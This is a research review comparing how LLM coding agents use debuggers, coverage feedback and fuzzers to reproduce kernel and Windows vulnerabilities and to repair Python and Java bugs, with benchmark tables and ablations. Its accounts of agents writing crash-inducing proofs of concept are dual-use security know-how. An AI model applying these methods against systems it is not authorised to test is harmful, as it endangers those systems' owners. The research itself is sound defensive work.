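XHigh reproduced 11 bugs only in the first run and seven only in the second, although nothing had changed between them. This suggests that two runs could easily differ by four or five bugs through chance alone. A drop of one bug is too small to distinguish from that variation, and a real benefit of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

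DebugHarness gained 12.5 points in repair from its full set of debugging tools, and five from GDB alone. K-REPRO's test would probably have shown a 12.5-point benefit in at least one of the two models, but it is too noisy to rule out a five-point benefit.

The commit message, in which a developer explains the patch, mattered much more than being able to inspect the running kernel with GDB. Without the message, XHigh reproduced 17 fewer bugs and Medium 11 fewer. Most of the messages acknowledged a bug that could be triggered but gave no steps for triggering it, so the agents apparently benefited from the short explanation of what was wrong.

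Pu and colleagues examined ten of XHigh's successful runs with GDB for an explanation. The agents mainly used GDB to confirm that a PoC reached the right code or changed a value as expected. They sometimes found that the compiler had optimised a variable away, but they could generally work around this. They rarely changed the PoC substantially after these checks, because the guess they were checking was usually right.

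GDB rarely helped the agent correct a wrong guess about a bug's cause. The researchers examined 13 bugs that had public explanations but that the agent had never reproduced under any conditions. The agent failed on three because of the test environment, such as a kernel setting, and on two because it couldn't get the timing right. For the other eight, it had misunderstood the cause or understood only part of it.

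One of these eight was a bug in netfilter, the part of the kernel that filters network traffic. The patch and its message mention a kind of object called a set, and the agent concluded that the kernel was using a set after freeing it. The memory error involved a related object, a chain, which neither the patch nor its message named. The agent kept trying to cause an error that couldn't happen. A breakpoint in the code that handles sets could have fired on every attempt and shown plausible values without giving the agent any reason to consider chains.

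Reading more code solved another of the hard cases, a bug in the kernel's encryption code that appears only when the kernel uses a certain kind of implementation. Most agents read the interface definitions and missed this condition. In one run, XHigh found it by searching the code behind the interface, then reproduced the bug. This version had not been given the advice on hypotheses, so the advice didn't guarantee a more thorough search.

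What an agent starts with may also explain why a debugger seems to matter more for repair than for reproduction. A repair agent starts with a crash and has to find the cause, which is what a debugger is good for. K-REPRO's agent started with the patch, which usually points to the cause, and had to produce the crash. In the toy program from the first section, the engineer needed a watchpoint to trace the zero in `count` back to the loop, but would already have known where to look after seeing the patch that changes `<=` to `<`.

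Without GDB, the agent still received the sanitizer's reports and the kernel's messages, and it could read the status files that show the state of the Linux kernel. Both models used those files in about a third of cases even when GDB was available. The experiment therefore measures what GDB adds to an agent that already gets a fair amount of feedback from each run.

### Race conditions

K-REPRO did badly on race conditions. XHigh reproduced seven of the 24 in the set (29%), compared with 49 of the other 76 bugs (64%). Medium reproduced five of the 24. Use-after-free bugs and double-free bugs (where a program frees the same memory twice) were also harder than out-of-bounds accesses, even when no race was involved.

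GDB didn't help much with race conditions because the agent had to make two operations overlap in the right way, and inspecting a value at a breakpoint doesn't do that. Even a recording of the execution would help only after the agent had triggered the failure once.

A fuzzer seems to suit this problem better, because it can run a program thousands of times with small variations. *SyzHarness* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, combines a language model with Syzkaller, a widely used kernel fuzzer, and doesn't use a debugger. The model reads the patch and writes the sequence of operations that should lead to the bug, but leaves uncertain values open for Syzkaller to try many options. If nothing crashes, the model revises the sequence, up to four times.

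SyzHarness reproduced 78 of 100 KernelCTF bugs, including 19 of 24 race conditions, with GPT-5.2-Codex, a newer model than K-REPRO's. With GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it still reproduced 70 of what appear to be the same 100 bugs K-REPRO attempted. But SyzHarness was much slower. It had about 24 hours per bug, and its successful runs averaged 2.9 hours, compared with 12 minutes for XHigh's.

The fuzzer accounts for a good part of this result. On a sample of 60 bugs, SyzHarness reproduced 47, while the model reproduced 39 when it had to choose every value itself. In one case, the model identified the right field in a request to a storage device but picked a value that didn't trigger the bug, and Syzkaller found one that did.

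Li and colleagues also checked their PoCs more strictly. K-REPRO's automatic script counted any kernel crash, though its researchers inspected XHigh's successes in the main test by hand. SyzHarness also ran each PoC on the patched kernel, and accepted it only if the crash was consistent with the bug the patch fixed and no longer happened there. These checks reduced the count from 80 to 78, so crashes from unrelated bugs probably didn't inflate K-REPRO's results by much either.

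### Telling the agent how far its input got

Many ordinary programs are harder to inspect than the kernel code in K-REPRO's tests. With these programs, as in CyberGym, the agent may learn only that its input didn't cause a crash, not how close the input came to the bug.

Li, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation*, built an agent called DrillAgent to deal with this. ("Proof of vulnerability" is another name for a PoC.) DrillAgent first analyses the bug and then compiles the program twice, once with a sanitizer and once to record coverage (which parts of the code ran).

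The agent starts by writing inputs that get as close as possible to the vulnerable function. After each attempt, DrillAgent reports which functions on the way to the crash ran, and it can provide line-by-line detail on request. Once some inputs come close, the agent tries to adapt them to trigger the bug and checks the result with the sanitizer copy.

Despite the paper's title, coverage data contains much less than the program's full state. If the lines after a check didn't run, the model can tell that its input failed the check, but it has to work out from the source what value would have passed. A debugger could show the value that failed.

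DrillAgent wrote working PoCs for 55 of 190 SEC-bench bugs (28.9%). The best published result at the time was 36 of 200 (18%), which matches OpenHands' score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DrillAgent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of its work, so some of the improvement probably came from the newer model.

A second comparison used Sonnet 4.5 in both agents, on a random sample of 60 bugs:

| Agent | Budget per bug | Bugs reproduced (of 60) | Average cost per bug |
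|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DrillAgent | $1.50 | 15 | $1.93 |
| OpenHands | $1.50 | 6 | $1.53 |
| OpenHands | No limit | 18 | $6.04 |

DrillAgent went over its budget because it always finished at least one full attempt. At roughly the same cost, it reproduced more than twice as many bugs as OpenHands. With no spending limit, OpenHands reproduced more bugs than DrillAgent had on its budget, but the researchers didn't try DrillAgent without a limit. DrillAgent's design seems to make PoCs cheaper but may not make many more of them possible.

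In a test on 30 bugs that DrillAgent had already solved, it solved 17 without coverage feedback. Choosing only solved bugs exaggerates the effect of removing coverage, because even an unchanged agent would probably miss some of them on a second try. K-REPRO's XHigh failed to repeat 11 of its 56 successes, or about a fifth. At that rate, an unchanged DrillAgent would miss about six of the 30, nearly half of the 13 it missed without coverage.

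Removing the initial analysis of the bug's cause reduced the number slightly more, leaving 15 of the 30. This fits K-REPRO's finding that success depends heavily on understanding the bug correctly at the start.

Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from coverage in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*. Their agent, PAGENT, builds on OpenHands and receives the location of a possible bug and a static analysis of how data could get there. After each failed input, it also gets a report of which functions ran, how much of each one ran and how long the program took. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PAGENT reproduced 130 of 203 bugs from CyberGym. Without the feedback from failed runs, the number of successful proofs of concept fell by about 42% with that model and about 25% with the older DeepSeek-V3.1.

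One of these bugs was in a disassembler that supports many kinds of processor. PAGENT's input ran the code for a similar processor instead of the code that contained the bug. The coverage report showed which file had run, and PAGENT corrected its mistake. With only the exit code, the agent might have spent many attempts adjusting irrelevant details.

An agent could get some of the same information from GDB by setting a breakpoint in the vulnerable function. Neither study compared a debugger with coverage reports, so it's unclear whether a debugger would have worked as well. A coverage report has the advantage that the agent doesn't need to decide beforehand where to look.

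Coverage helped much less in the kernel. SyzHarness can also give its model feedback on whether an attempt reached the patched file, function and lines. On the sample of 60 bugs, it reproduced 46 without this feedback and 47 with it, though it reproduced many of them sooner with the feedback. The gain in reproductions may have been small because such feedback is most useful when inputs often fall short, and K-REPRO's breakpoints showed that its agents usually reached the code they were aiming for.

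### Programs without source code

Companies usually sell software as compiled files without the source, so an agent can't add print statements or build with sanitizers. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) studied this situation on Windows in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (COTS means "commercial off-the-shelf"). Lee and Zhang had also worked on SEC-bench.

The study centres on 20 components of Windows services. These accept requests from other programs and often run with higher privileges than those programs. The bugs are race conditions that lead to a use-after-free or a double free. An attacker who can exploit one may be able to use an ordinary program to gain the service's privileges.

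The researchers' agent, Slyp, first reads decompiled code (an approximate reconstruction of the source from the machine code) and reports functions that look vulnerable. It then tries to write a proof of concept (PoC) that crashes the service.

Slyp has ten debugging tools, built on WinDbg. The most important one compiles a PoC on a Windows virtual machine, runs it and captures any crash, including the call stack and registers. The others let the model send commands to the debugger, find and start services, attach the debugger to a running program, and pause or resume the machine. The researchers also turned on page heap, a Windows setting that makes a program stop at the instruction that misuses heap memory. Page heap catches some of the errors a sanitizer would, and it doesn't require recompiling the program.

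The second stage filters the reports from the first, some of which may be wrong because the model misread or invented something. Slyp counts a report as confirmed only if the debugger records a suitable failure, such as an invalid memory access, and the call stack leads back to the suspected function.

A crash is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but the absence of a crash proves little. All 40 test cases were real vulnerabilities, and Slyp's best configuration confirmed 27 of them. An analyst who discarded every unconfirmed report would have missed the other 13. Because the test included no false reports, it also doesn't show how many the second stage would reject.

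False reports were fairly rare in the first stage. With GPT-5.4, Slyp found all 64 known vulnerable functions and wrongly reported two others. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6 with its default tools, found 49 and wrongly reported 17 others. The list of known vulnerable functions came partly from the tested agents' own findings, so Slyp may still have missed bugs in these components.

The differences between agents were much larger in the second stage. The researchers tested several sets of tools, using GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and both models in Slyp:

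| Agent and tools | GPT-5.4 (of 40) | Opus 4.6 (of 40) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex CLI or Claude Code, basic code-reading tools | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus the tool that runs a PoC and captures crashes | 13 | 13 |
| The same, with all of Slyp's tools | 22 | 26 |
| Slyp, basic code-reading tools | 2 | 1 |
| Slyp, plus the tool that runs a PoC and captures crashes | 11 | 14 |
| Slyp, all tools | 23 | 27 |

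Codex CLI and Claude Code performed almost as well as Slyp when they had the same tools, so the rest of Slyp's scaffold made little difference at this stage. The model mattered more. Even with all its tools, Slyp confirmed only five cases when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study.

According to Lee and colleagues, the first row shows zeros because the agents could not run their PoCs on Windows and lacked the information needed to connect to the components. Being unable to run PoCs seems to have mattered more, because in the second row both agents confirmed 13 cases once they could run a PoC, even though they still lacked Slyp's tools for looking up connection details.

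The table doesn't isolate the debugger's contribution. The single tool in the second row uses a debugger to capture the crash, but it is also the first tool that lets the agents run anything. Much of the gain from zero to 13 might have come from ordinary error messages and a note that the service had crashed. The next step adds the remaining nine debugging tools, better tools for reading machine code, and the tools for connecting to the components. Any of these could explain the additional nine to 13 cases.

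Slyp also found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities outside the benchmark, seven in other Windows services and eight in kernel drivers. The study found another 24 in the benchmark's own components, and its reports to Microsoft earned $203,000 in rewards altogether. In the drivers, Slyp used the same code-reading and debugging tools but didn't need the ones for connecting to service components. The researchers didn't repeat the kernel work without the debugger. To measure how much the debugger contributed, they would have to keep the tool that runs PoCs and remove only the other nine debugging tools.

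## What happens when an agent is given an ordinary debugger?

An ordinary debugger doesn't reliably help an agent fix bugs. In the most careful test so far, agents that already had a shell fixed about as many bugs with a debugger as without one, and agents that had a debugger instead of a shell fixed fewer. In an earlier test on agents with no shell, the debugger lowered the repair rates of some models and raised those of others.

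Researchers have run most of the controlled tests on general Python bugs, such as a function that returns the wrong value, rather than on security tasks. Python checks every list index, so the overflow in the toy program would have raised an error at the faulty line instead of silently changing `count`. A debugger has less hidden damage to reveal in Python programs, so the results may understate its value for memory-safety bugs.

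### ChatDBG

*ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that lets a language model control a debugger. The system adds a chat to GDB, LLDB or pdb. After a crash, the programmer can type normal debugger commands or ask a question in English, such as why a variable is null. To answer, the model runs debugger commands and reads their output. It then explains the bug, suggests a fix and returns control to the programmer, who decides whether to use the fix.

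In one example, a student's program repeatedly samples red and blue marbles and is supposed to record the share of blue ones in each sample. After five trials the list of results has 150 entries instead of 5, and the student asks why. The model prints the length of the list, looks up what the sampling function expects, and reads the student's function for calculating the share. That function returns the whole sample, so every trial adds all its marbles to the list. The length is the only useful value the model gets from the paused program, and the rest of its answer comes from code and documentation.

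ChatDBG spares the model the harder parts of using a debugger, such as deciding where to put a breakpoint or when to stop stepping. A Python program has already stopped at the error when the model takes over, and the instructions suggest only commands for inspecting it, such as printing a value or moving up the call stack. The model also starts with a call stack that shows the values of variables, with long lists cut short.

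Levin and colleagues tested ChatDBG with a version of GPT-4 on 22 unpublished Python programs written by students, running each ten times. When the user asked only "why?", ChatDBG explained the bug correctly and gave a usable fix in 57% of runs. Asking about the specific failure raised this to 67%, and a standard follow-up request raised it to 85%. The model issued at most 12 commands per run, and sometimes none.

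The model did nearly twice as well when it could run commands as when it had only the detailed call stack. The commands included new ones for fetching code and documentation, so debugger access alone doesn't explain the gain. Fourteen of the programs were notebooks, in which code sits in separate cells that the user can run in any order. Running commands rarely helped on those unless the model could use one that collected the earlier code affecting a variable.

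The researchers also tested ChatDBG on eight bugs in C and C++ programs, including four buffer overflows, which are closer to security work. Of ChatDBG's suggestions, 36% fixed the root cause and another 55% fixed only the immediate cause of the crash. For the overflows, it tended to suggest a copying function that stops at the end of the buffer but silently discards the rest of the input. The researchers didn't try these bugs without the debugger, so the results don't show how much it helped.

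### debug-gym

ChatDBG relied on a programmer to decide when and what to ask. *debug-gym*, which Microsoft released in March 2025, tested whether models could use pdb without that help. The agent sends commands and receives results as text, while the program runs in a sandbox. It can list, read and rewrite files and run the tests. With pdb, it can also set breakpoints, step through the program and print values.

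The researchers built three simple agents and tried them with nine models. The "rewrite" agent had no debugger, the "debug" agent had pdb from the start, and the "debug(5)" agent got pdb only after five rewrites, like a programmer who opens a debugger after the obvious fixes fail. Each agent was limited to 50 steps and ten rewrites, and the researchers ran every test three times.

The researchers used three benchmarks. In the one from Aider, the agent writes simple functions. Mini-nightmare is a set of short programs with bugs that the researchers planted by hand. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real issues from Python projects on GitHub, and an agent may have to search a large codebase before it can fix one.

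Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, summarise how pdb changed the repair rates of five models on SWE-bench Lite:

| Model (2025 results) | Repair rate with pdb, compared with no pdb |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Lower |
| GPT-4o-mini | Lower |
| o1-preview | Higher |
| o3-mini | Higher |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Higher |

All five models are now several generations old. The three that improved are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting. They were also newer than the other two, so it's unclear from the comparison whether reasoning or general ability caused the improvement. Even with pdb, the agents rarely solved more than half of the issues, according to Microsoft's project summary, *Debug-gym*. The summary calls the gains promising, but it graphs only the best results and doesn't mention the models that got worse.

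The agents had no general shell, which probably made pdb more valuable to them than it would be to most current agents. To see a value partway through a run, an agent without pdb had to use one of its ten rewrites to add a print statement. Pdb let agents evaluate almost any Python expression and keep their rewrites for fixes.

### Comparing pdb with a shell

Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, compared pdb directly with a shell. They used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people have checked, and two open-weight models. One agent had a shell. Another had pdb and a restricted way of running Python scripts, and a third had both pdb and the shell. All three had the same budget and the same tools for searching, editing and running tests. Each ran three times on every issue, and these are the average shares that they fixed:

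| Model | Shell only | pdb only | Shell and pdb |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 57.9% |

Replacing the shell with pdb lowered Nemotron's score by about seven points and GPT-OSS's by about 16. GPT-OSS also used roughly twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for each issue it solved. Adding pdb while keeping the shell raised the scores by only 1.4 and 1.2 points, about as much as they normally vary between runs. This suggests that the drops came from losing the shell and that the debugger itself did no harm.

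A weaker tool is still worth having if an agent can use it to fix bugs that it can't fix with the stronger one. In a single run of each agent, each fixed some bugs that the other missed, but this could be due to chance, since two runs of the same agent also fix different bugs. Magnuson and colleagues therefore estimated the chance that at least one of two runs would fix a given bug. If the shell agent fixed the bug in *s* of its three runs and the pdb agent fixed it in *p*, the chance for one run of each is 1 − (3 − *s*)(3 − *p*)/9. With *s* = 1 and *p* = 2, for example, it is 7/9.

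Averaged over all 500 issues, one run of each agent gave 60.3% with Nemotron and 60.0% with GPT-OSS. Two runs of the shell agent gave 62.7% with Nemotron and 64.7% with GPT-OSS, so a user with two attempts would do better to run the shell agent twice.

An earlier trial, with one run of each agent, had favored the debugger more. With Nemotron, the pdb agent fixed 57.0% of the issues and the shell agent fixed 55.6%. Magnuson and colleagues attribute much of this to chance, but chance can't easily explain all of it. GPT-OSS's score with pdb fell from 52.2% in the trial to 40.3% in the main study, where the standard deviation between runs was only 0.8 points. Something else in the setup probably changed too, so the size of the gap between pdb and the shell may depend on details of the scaffold.

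The study provides little evidence about complicated bugs, because only 22 of the 500 official fixes changed three or more files. The agents could also read and run the failing tests, which gave them a quick way to check each attempt. The shell agent could in principle have started pdb itself, but Magnuson and colleagues don't report whether it did.

### Why models use debuggers badly

An agent with a debugger sometimes doesn't use it. In early runs, Magnuson and colleagues' pdb agent often edited files without inspecting the program, then alternated between failing tests and more blind edits until its budget ran out. They then locked the editing tool until the agent had run one successful debugger command. Blind editing became less common, although they give no figures. One compulsory command doesn't ensure that the agent inspects anything useful, and even with this rule, the pdb agent still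 did worse than the shell agent.

Each debugger command also tends to return only a small piece of information. A person can step through 20 lines in a few seconds, but an agent has to generate a command and read the reply at every step. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) argues that agents need high-level summaries of a program's state instead. GPT-OSS's higher token use with pdb fits this explanation, but Nemotron's costs were similar with either tool. K-REPRO's agents almost never stepped through code, so they largely avoided the problem.

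A wrong step can also force an agent to repeat work. pdb can't run a program backwards, so an agent that steps over the function it needed to enter has to restart the program and return to that point. This could plausibly cause failures, but none of these studies tested it. The closest evidence is that DebugHarness did better with rr and pwndbg added to GDB, but pwndbg may explain some or all of that gain.

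Daxerer and colleagues say that scaffolds have to guard against invalid commands and long output. Levin and colleagues found that extra features sometimes lowered ChatDBG's success rate. They suspected that longer prompts were confusing the model but didn't test this separately. Magnuson and colleagues fixed one kind of invalid command. Their models kept calling the `replace_text` editing tool `search_replace`, and accepting both names stopped the errors. The tool wasn't a debugger, and they don't say whether the fix led to more repairs.

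The strongest evidence that the interface matters concerns several of these problems together. According to Daxerer and colleagues, the success rate of the repair agent InspectCoder fell from 67.9% to 25.7% when it used pdb directly, without the usual software between the agent and the debugger.

Microsoft's explanation is that training data contains few records of anyone using a debugger. Programmers often publish their code and fixes, but seldom the commands they typed to find a bug. The debug-gym researchers also suspected that their agents were too simple. Both explanations were conjecture, since the experiments did not vary the training or the agent's basic design. Magnuson and colleagues say training may have affected their results too. Nemotron's developers list SWE-bench Verified among the sources for its training tasks, so the model may already have practised similar repairs with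 a shell.

### Training on debugging traces

If lack of practice is the problem, training should help. Microsoft planned to train a model to gather information about a bug and pass it to a second model, which would write the fix. But a later project from the same group, *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025), trained models to fix bugs without a dedicated debugger.

Sonwane and colleagues asked an agent to add features to software projects and kept the cases where it accidentally broke a test. They had Claude Sonnet 4 fix these bugs and others from existing collections, then trained smaller models on records of its successful attempts. The best model, FrogBoss, solved 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its tools were a file editor, a shell, a search tool and a command for finishing the task. FrogBoss could have started pdb from the shell, but the researchers didn't set out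 to teach it that.

In the 2026 paper *SWE-PDB*, Jiaxing Liu, Xing Hu and Xin Xia trained models to use pdb. As Magnuson and colleagues describe it, models without this training seldom inspected the running program even when they had pdb. Training significantly improved both their use of the debugger and their repair results. This supports Microsoft's guess that lack of practice is part of the problem. It is weaker evidence that agents need a debugger, because practice at fixing bugs probably helps an agent regardless of its tools. A fair comparison would give another model the same amount of training with only a shell.

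Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, instead used debugging traces to train models to predict what a debugger would show. They recorded the values of variables while Python programs ran, then generated sequences of debugger commands that moved through those recordings. Given the code, the current state and a command such as "step over", the model predicts the next state.

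The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was right more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands. On CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, it correctly predicted the output from the input 83.2% of the time and a suitable input from the output 66.5% of the time. An agent could use such a model to explore code it can't run.

However, small errors would add up over a long session. If each prediction were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, 20 predictions in a row would all be right only about 36% of the time. The model can also predict earlier states from later ones, but several earlier states can lead to the same result. If a sum is 5, the two numbers might have been 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. A recording made with rr would contain the actual numbers.

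Beck and colleagues trained the model to predict the result of a command that someone else had chosen. They didn't train it to choose commands or fix bugs, so it's unclear whether a model that predicts execution well would also use pdb better.

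## Which debugger interfaces have been designed for agents?

Three research teams have published debugger interfaces built for coding agents, and each reports that its interface helped agents repair more bugs. InspectCoder puts a layer of software between the agent and pdb. Debug2Fix delegates debugging to a second agent. The Agent-centric Debugging Interface (ADI) replaces line-by-line commands with a record of a whole function call. The teams tested these interfaces only on Python and Java bugs. However, *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, which introduced ADI, reports that an earlier security agent, EnIGMA, already had a wrapped version of GDB.

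### A bug to follow through all three

Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, has a function that reports which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. The result is a grid with a 1 for each dependency and a 0 everywhere else. Programmers can join two models into a larger one, and `_cstack` then builds the new grid from two smaller ones, `left` and `right`. It should copy `right` into the bottom corner of the new grid, but it fills that corner with ones:

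```python
cright = np.zeros((noutp, right.shape[1]))
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = 1   # should be "= right"
```

In the reported case, `right` is `[[1, 0], [0, 1]]`, so each output depends on one input. The faulty line changes this to `[[1, 1], [1, 1]]`, which adds two false dependencies. The program doesn't crash, and only the second of two calls to `_cstack` produces the wrong result.

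The ADI paper tested a simple agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this bug. With a shell and no debugger, the agent edited the code before it knew the cause, reran its test and got the same wrong grid. With plain pdb, it exchanged 29 messages with the debugger without clear progress, then went back to writing a test script.

### InspectCoder: a layer that tracks the program's state

pdb accepts different commands at different times. A command that works while the program is paused may fail after it has crashed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InspectCoder*, found that models lost track of this. A model might try to set a breakpoint after a crash, for example, which could ruin the session. Long debugger output also confused the models.

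The InspectWare layer tracks which of five states the session is in and rejects commands that don't fit that state. It also shortens the output and gives the model the current call stack and list of breakpoints. The model can set a breakpoint, continue or restart the program, run Python code while the program is paused, or finish by proposing a repair. It can request several actions in one turn. A second agent turns the proposed repair into a patch and tests it.

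Wang and colleagues didn't try the Astropy bug, but the available actions show roughly what the model would see. It could pause on the last line of `_cstack` and print `right` and `cright`. It would stop first in the harmless call. InspectWare deletes a breakpoint once it has triggered, so the model would have to set it again to catch the second call, where `right` is correct and the corner of `cright` is full of ones. The model could then copy `right` into that corner, let the program continue and check the final grid without editing the file.

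The bugs in the experiment came from Qwen2.5-Max's failed attempts at two sets of programming problems, 607 from BigCodeBench and 151 from LiveCodeBench. The same model then tried to repair its code, with up to five patches per bug. The faulty function was already identified, so the agent had much less searching to do than an agent on SWE-bench.

InspectCoder fixed 412 of the 607 BigCodeBench bugs. The strongest competitor, LDB, which logs variables throughout the run and gives the log to the model, fixed 392. On the harder LiveCodeBench bugs, InspectCoder fixed 19 and LDB fixed 12. The researchers report relative improvements of 5% to 60%, but the absolute gains were 3.3 percentage points on BigCodeBench and 4.6 on LiveCodeBench.

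The ablation produced much larger differences. These are the results for the BigCodeBench bugs:

| Version | Bugs fixed | Cost per bug | Time per bug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full InspectCoder | 67.9% | $0.022 | 122 s |
| No trial changes to the running program | 63.9% | $0.020 | 182 s |
| No inspection of values | 61.1% | $0.024 | 207 s |
| Model imagines the debugger's output | 58.9% | $0.022 | 559 s |
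| Real pdb without InspectWare | 25.7% | $0.031 | 235 s |

Using pdb directly was far worse than having no real debugger. According to this table, InspectWare restored 256 fixes. The paper's text puts InspectWare's contribution at only 5.44 points, or 33 fixes, and doesn't explain the conflict. The overall pass rate and fixes per dollar in the same table both match 25.7%, which suggests that the text is wrong, although fixes per hour matches neither figure.

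Even if 25.7% is correct, it may exaggerate the value of the layer. The researchers say they tried direct access early in development, so the rest of the agent may have been less polished too. The comparison with the imagined debugger better shows what a working debugger adds. The gain in that comparison was nine points, and the real debugger was more than four times as fast.

### Debug2Fix: a second agent that answers questions

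In Debug2Fix, from February 2026, only a separate debugging agent operates the debugger. The main agent sends it a question in plain language and a failing test, and can suggest lines or variables to examine. The debugging agent has up to 25 steps and can read code but not edit it. It replies with an answer, the values it observed and their location in the code.

For the Astropy bug, the main agent might ask which function first returns a wrong grid. A good reply would say that `_cstack` does so on its second call, give the values of `right` and `cright` as evidence, and include the number of the faulty line. The main agent would see only that reply, so the breakpoints and failed attempts wouldn't take up space in its context. But it would also have no easy way to notice a mistake by the debugging agent.

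Garg and Huang also simplified the debugger. One command builds the project, starts the test, attaches the debugger and sets the first breakpoints. When these steps were separate commands, the agent often hit timeouts or did them in the wrong order.

They tested three models on 186 Java bugs from GitBug-Java, using the same model for both agents:

| Setup | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
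|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No debugger | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Main agent has the debugging tools | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Debugging agent available | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Debugging agent required before editing | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

Garg and Huang claim a gain of over 20%, which is a relative figure for GPT-5. It rose from 60.2% to 73.1%, an increase of about 21%, or 12.9 percentage points. The other two models gained 11.3 and 9.8 points.

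These gains depended on a rule that locked the editing tools until the main agent had consulted the debugging agent. Without the rule, the models used the debugging agent on only 65% to 70% of the bugs and gained between 2.3 and 5.1 points. The rule may have helped partly by making the main agent investigate before editing. Garg and Huang didn't test a second agent that investigated with a shell and print statements, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the debugger.

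Giving the debugging tools to the main agent made little difference to two models' scores, but Sonnet's fell by 11 points. The debugger itself probably did not cause the drop, since the agent used it on only 17 bugs and fixed 14 of them, compared with 11 of the same bugs without it. The longer list of tools may have distracted the model on the other bugs, or the drop may be partly due to chance.

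On 400 Python tasks from SWE-Bench-Live, the debugging agent was optional and the gains were smaller:

| Model | No debugger | Debugging agent available | Tasks on which the model used it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 31.2% | 36.2% | 61.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.3% | 38.5% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 40.4% | 8.1% |

Garg and Huang emphasise that a debugging agent let weaker models match or beat a stronger one. On GitBug-Java, Haiku with the debugging agent beat Sonnet without it by 6.6 points, and GPT-5 with the agent came within three points of Sonnet. On SWE-Bench-Live, neither model matched Sonnet. When all three models had the agent, Sonnet scored highest on both benchmarks.

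The extra agent can greatly increase token use. With compulsory debugging on GitBug-Java, GPT-5's total nearly tripled, from 347,000 to 995,000 tokens per bug. Haiku's rose by about half. Sonnet's rose by only 13%, because its main agent had less work to do.

In 17 of 50 sampled failures with GPT-5, the main agent wrote a bad patch even though the debugging agent had given it a correct answer. In another 18, the debugger never started properly, usually because the project or its test wouldn't build.

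Magnuson and colleagues tried a similar design in an early trial on SWE-bench Verified and saw no benefit. Nemotron fixed 52.4% of the issues with a debugging agent and 55.6% with a shell, while GPT-OSS fixed 53.8% with a debugging agent and 58.4% with a shell. This is weak evidence against the design because they ran each version only once and don't say whether the version with the debugging agent also had a shell, as Debug2Fix did.

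*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) makes debugging a fixed stage instead of something the main agent requests. A debugging agent runs tests meant to reproduce the bug, then fills in a form with the suspected location, the path from there to the failure and a suggested fix. SWE-Doctor rejects a diagnosis if the agent hasn't collected any evidence from a run, but the agent can collect that evidence without using pdb. On 50 difficult issues, SWE-Doctor fixed 28 with this stage and 24 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

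### ADI: one function call at a time

ADI's unit of inspection is the Frame Lifetime Trace, a record of one function call from start to finish. It contains the arguments, each line that ran, the variables that each line changed and the value that the function returned. It also identifies the function that made the call and any functions called in turn. For the second call to `_cstack`, the model sees roughly this:

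```text
_cstack, call 2 (called by _separable, call 1)
left = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]    right = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]
line 244:  cright = [[0, 0], [0, 0], [0, 0], [0, 0]]
line 245:  cright = [[0, 0], [0, 0], [1, 1], [1, 1]]
returns [[1, 1, 0, 0], [1, 1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1, 1], [0, 0, 1, 1]]
```

The record shows that `right` was correct on entry and that line 245 wrote the unwanted 1s, so the model doesn't have to guess which variable to print.

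To find this call, the model first requests a call tree, which lists the functions called up to three levels down, with their arguments and results. It can then set a breakpoint on a function, with a condition on, for example, the shape of `right`, and move forwards or backwards between matching calls. It can also run a statement at a chosen line, for example to print both parts of the grid.

Recording every line of every function would be slow, so ADI first records only the order of the function calls. When the model selects a call, ADI reruns the program and records that call in detail. It did this about five times per task, taking roughly four seconds in total. Because ADI relies on reruns, moving backwards works only if the program behaves the same way each time, whereas rr replays a single recorded run. ADI also shortens long loops by keeping only the first and last passes.

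The researchers compared three versions of one agent on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. All three could run shell commands. The table shows the share of issues fixed and the average cost per issue:

| Model | No debugger | Plain pdb | ADI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.0% ($1.02) | 55.8% ($1.62) | 63.8% ($1.28) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.4% ($0.49) | 45.0% ($0.89) | 51.2% ($0.58) |
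| GPT-4o | 32.6% ($0.87) | 31.2% ($1.09) | 36.2% ($0.93) |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.2% (–) | 28.4% (–) | 31.4% (–) |

Plain pdb raised the agent's cost and hardly changed its score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent tried pdb on 191 issues, stepped to the next line about ten times on each, and gave up debugging on 53% of them. ADI raised the same model's score by 8.8 points. The cost per fixed issue was about $1.85 without a debugger, $2.01 with ADI and $2.90 with pdb.

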